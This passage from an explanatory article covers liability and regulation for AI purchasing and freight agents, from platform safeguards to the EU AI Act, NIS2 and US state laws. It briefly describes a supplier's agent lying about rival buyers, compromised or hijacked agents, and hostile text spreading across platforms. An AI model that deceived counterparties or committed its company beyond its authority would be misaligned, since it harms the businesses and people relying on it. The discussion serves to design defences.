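If the supermarket owned the farm and the trucks, it could stop the order and turn the trucks back itself. It could also read all the logs, test the whole system and make its agents check permissions before every purchase. Using an outside developer's model wouldn't change this much. Reid and colleagues treat a company and its AI vendor as jointly deploying one agent, so the system can stay in the first tier.

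On a shared freight platform, the supermarket still controls its own agent, but it needs the other members' agreement for most other protections. Reid and colleagues divide these between the contract that the members sign and the software that the platform runs. Four of their proposals would have helped with the tomato order:

- A shared vocabulary, so that "confirmed" can't mean "we have reserved the crates" to one agent and "we have received your message" to another.
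- A final exchange in which both agents restate the terms before they commit, which a manager can check.
- A cooling-off period before the deal takes effect.
- Standards of conduct, which could forbid agents to invent rival buyers.

The cooling-off period is the simplest safeguard. If orders above $5,000 had waited two hours, the manager could have cancelled the order before the farm picked anything. A relief agency might not be able to wait that long.

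Standards of conduct would make the farm's false claim a breach of the platform's rules, so the supermarket wouldn't have to prove that the lie was important enough to justify cancelling the contract. The standards might not prevent the lie, though. Reid and colleagues warn that even if a company promises fair dealing, its agent can interpret its instructions differently mid-negotiation. The threat of dismissal or a lawsuit doesn't deter an agent, so the penalty has to fall on the company behind it.

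For disputes, the agreement would name arbitrators, define what counts as evidence and set the cancellation periods. Reid and colleagues write that this works "only at human speed". An arbitrator might award the supermarket $3,600 a month later. That is far better than going to court over such a small sum, but it comes too late to save the tomatoes.

They also want the members to test their agents together in a sandbox, a copy of the platform where no order is real. One member could play a dishonest supplier, or the testers could plant a compromised agent and see how far the damage spreads. A company that tests alone has to guess how its counterparties' agents behave. However, joint tests would let suppliers study how a buyer's agent bargains, and rivals that pool data about their agents would have to stay within competition law. A single run also proves little, since identical supply-chain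 games have produced very different results.

In an open network, the supermarket's agent might find the farm through a public directory and know nothing else about it. There may be no platform to hold the money and no arbitrator, and the farm can return under another name. Reid and colleagues advise a company either to give its agent a very narrow job there or to deal only through infrastructure it has reason to trust. Even then, its agent should treat every counterparty as a possible adversary. The supermarket could then protect itself mainly by limiting what its own agent can spend and do.

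### Problems that nobody has the job of solving

Some failures are more than any company, or any group of cooperating companies, can deal with. Reid and colleagues found no existing organisation in a position to deal with them.

One unsolved problem is verifying agents' identities in open networks. Technical standards for signed credentials exist, but no widely trusted body issues such credentials to agents. Websites once had a similar problem, which a free service called Let's Encrypt largely solved by issuing security certificates automatically. Reid and colleagues suggest that a standards body with government funding might do the same for agents, but none has taken this on. Cancelling a credential is also hard, because the issuer can't reach everybody who might still accept it. If a criminal stole a farm's credential, some buyers would go on trusting it until it expired.

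Another problem is stopping a failure that spreads across platforms. Stock exchanges can halt trading when prices collapse, but if hostile text spread through several freight platforms and a shared directory of tools, each operator could stop only its own part. Reid and colleagues add that it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if its halt disrupted honest businesses. The *Quoine* decision suggests that operators should write the power to halt or reverse trades into their terms in advance.

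Companies also keep quiet about the subtler failures they discover internally, and public databases mostly record incidents that have already reached the news. This is one reason nobody knows how often interested parties manipulate supply-chain agents. The last gap is that an injured company may have nobody to sue when the harm has no decisive cause.

Reid and colleagues make no policy recommendations and leave legal questions to lawyers. Their work is based on published research and consultations, so it can show where responsibility is missing but doesn't measure how much damage results.

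### What the EU requires

The EU AI Act sets its strictest general requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. Their providers must manage risks, keep logs, allow human oversight and protect against attacks such as poisoned training data. Whether a supply-chain agent counts as high-risk depends on its intended use.

The EU AI Act's *Annex III* lists systems used as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. It also lists systems that evaluate and classify emergency calls, and systems that dispatch police, firefighters and medical aid or prioritise their dispatch. Freight, food supply and purchasing are not listed. The tool that screens 911 calls about car crashes in New Orleans would probably be covered if a European city used it. An agent that sent trucks of drinking water to flooded towns probably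 wouldn't be, unless it was dispatching the emergency services.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, delayed these requirements from August 2026 because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as lifts and medical devices. A system already in use before its date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. A city that installs a dispatch agent in November 2027 could therefore run it for more than two and a half years before these rules apply.

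The same regulation narrowed the meaning of "safety component". A system used solely for efficiency, automation or convenience now qualifies only if its failure would endanger health and safety. An ordinary scheduling agent is therefore even less likely to be high-risk, but an agent that controls the temperature of stored vaccines is a harder case. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* describes draft guidance from May 2026 on the category for critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

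One duty in the Act does apply to ordinary purchasing agents. Since August 2026, AI systems that deal directly with people have generally had to make clear that they are AI. A farmer who haggles with a supermarket's agent should therefore know that it is an AI. The rule doesn't require one company's agent to identify itself to another's.

Cybersecurity law covers more of the supply chain. The EU's NIS2 Directive, which member states apply through their own laws, sets duties for medium-sized and large organisations in essential sectors, including airlines, railways, shipping companies, ports, courier services and food wholesalers. It does not list ordinary road hauliers or shops that sell only to consumers. A covered company must manage its cyber risks, including those from its suppliers. It must also report a significant incident within 24 hours, give more detail within 72 hours and submit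 a final report about a month later.

These duties apply whatever software the company uses, so they cover an attack on its AI agent. But an incident under NIS2 has to compromise data or services. A malicious invoice that changed a supplier's bank details could qualify if the damage was serious enough. A farm that lied about its stock in an ordinary message probably wouldn't have caused an incident at all.

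### What the American state laws require

California, New York and Illinois regulate the companies that develop the most powerful AI models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue that have used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model. They must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report serious risks.

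New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It imposes similar duties on large developers but allows only 72 hours for incident reports, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and adds yearly independent audits from 2028.

C.H. Robinson earns far more than $500 million a year, but a freight broker that builds agents on existing models doesn't normally train a model of that size. Amazon is more likely to be an exception, because it develops large models and runs a huge delivery network. But these laws address catastrophic risks, which California defines as involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A manipulated tomato order would fall far below those thresholds, and the developer would have no duty under SB 53 to report it.

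### Voluntary standards and guidance

Most of the advice written specifically for AI agents is voluntary. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started an initiative on agent standards in early 2026 and consulted on how to secure agents, identify them and control what they may do. A company must follow NIST's standards only if a law or contract requires it to.

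Under Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (January 2026), organisations should limit what an agent can do before they deploy it and make particular people accountable for it. Britain's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) covers the security of AI systems from design to retirement. A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* summarises advice that American and Australian agencies issued with international partners on 1 May 2026. The advice is to start with low-risk tasks and build in security from the beginning.

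| Rule or guidance | Does it bind? | Does it reach an ordinary purchasing or freight agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Contract law | Yes | Yes |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Yes, from December 2027 for Annex III uses | Rarely, but it covers emergency dispatch |
| EU AI Act, duty to disclose AI | Yes | Yes, if the agent deals with people |
| NIS2 | Yes, through national law | Yes, if the company is in a listed sector and large enough |
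| California's SB 53 | Yes | Only through the model's developer |
| New York's and Illinois's laws | From January 2027 | Only through the model's developer |
| NIST, Singaporean, British and joint agency guidance | No | If the company chooses to follow it |

Voluntary guidance can still affect who pays. A supermarket can make a standard binding on its vendor by writing it into their contract. A court deciding whether a company was careless may also consider what the published guidance recommended. A company that let its agent spend $10,000 without ever rechecking the spending limit would have trouble defending that.

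### Do these disputes need new rules?

Those who think existing law is enough can point out that it assigns responsibility in the tomato case. The supermarket chose to use the agent, so it bears the consequences unless it can show that somebody else was at fault. It can protect itself by buying insurance, demanding better terms or using a platform with a cooling-off period. In 2021 the Law Commission, which advises the British government on law reform, concluded that English law could accommodate contracts carried out by software without new legislation.

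Companies can also build shared systems without a law. Reid and colleagues cite a 2025 trial by Swift, the network that banks use for international payments, in which 13 banks improved fraud detection together without sharing customers' data. Cross-company agents are still uncommon, so a law written now might require the wrong technology. The EU's experience supports this caution, as it said late standards had helped make its AI Act more burdensome to comply with than expected.

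The case for new rules is strongest where the injured party has no contract with whoever caused the harm. In Sanabria's model of a supply network, a bakery's inflated order could leave a café short of flour after an accident at a mill the café has never dealt with. The café can't enforce a cooling-off period that the bakery and the mill never agreed to. The Law Commission warned in a 2025 discussion paper that autonomous AI systems could cause harm for which nobody is liable.

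Small losses raise a different problem, because few companies would hire a lawyer and a technical expert over $3,600. If the same weakness cost 1,000 buyers that amount, the total would be $3.6 million, but each buyer might think it had just had a bad week. In 2024 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, called for a government system to collect reports of AI incidents. In supply chains, such a system could reveal that one fraudster, or one flaw in a popular agent, had caused many small losses. Companies have little reason to report voluntarily, because a company that reports an incident embarrasses itself and warns its competitors.

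Mandatory reporting would miss manipulation that companies never notice, including a vendor's slight preference for a sponsor. It could also produce thousands of useless reports if companies had to report every bad deal. A narrower duty could cover cases where an outsider took over an agent, or where an agent committed its company to a large transaction without authority. Companies under NIS2 already have a reporting process that could handle takeovers by outsiders.

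Existing contract law seems adequate for two companies that trade regularly on a platform with good rules, since they can adopt nearly everything Reid and colleagues propose for that tier by agreement. It is much weaker for outsiders like the café, and for agents that meet on open networks and may never deal with each other again. AI agents that trade across borders do not yet have the kind of shared rules that aviation has had for decades. As Reid and colleagues note, a flight from Sydney to Singapore involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems, and it is routine because both countries follow rules set through an international body.
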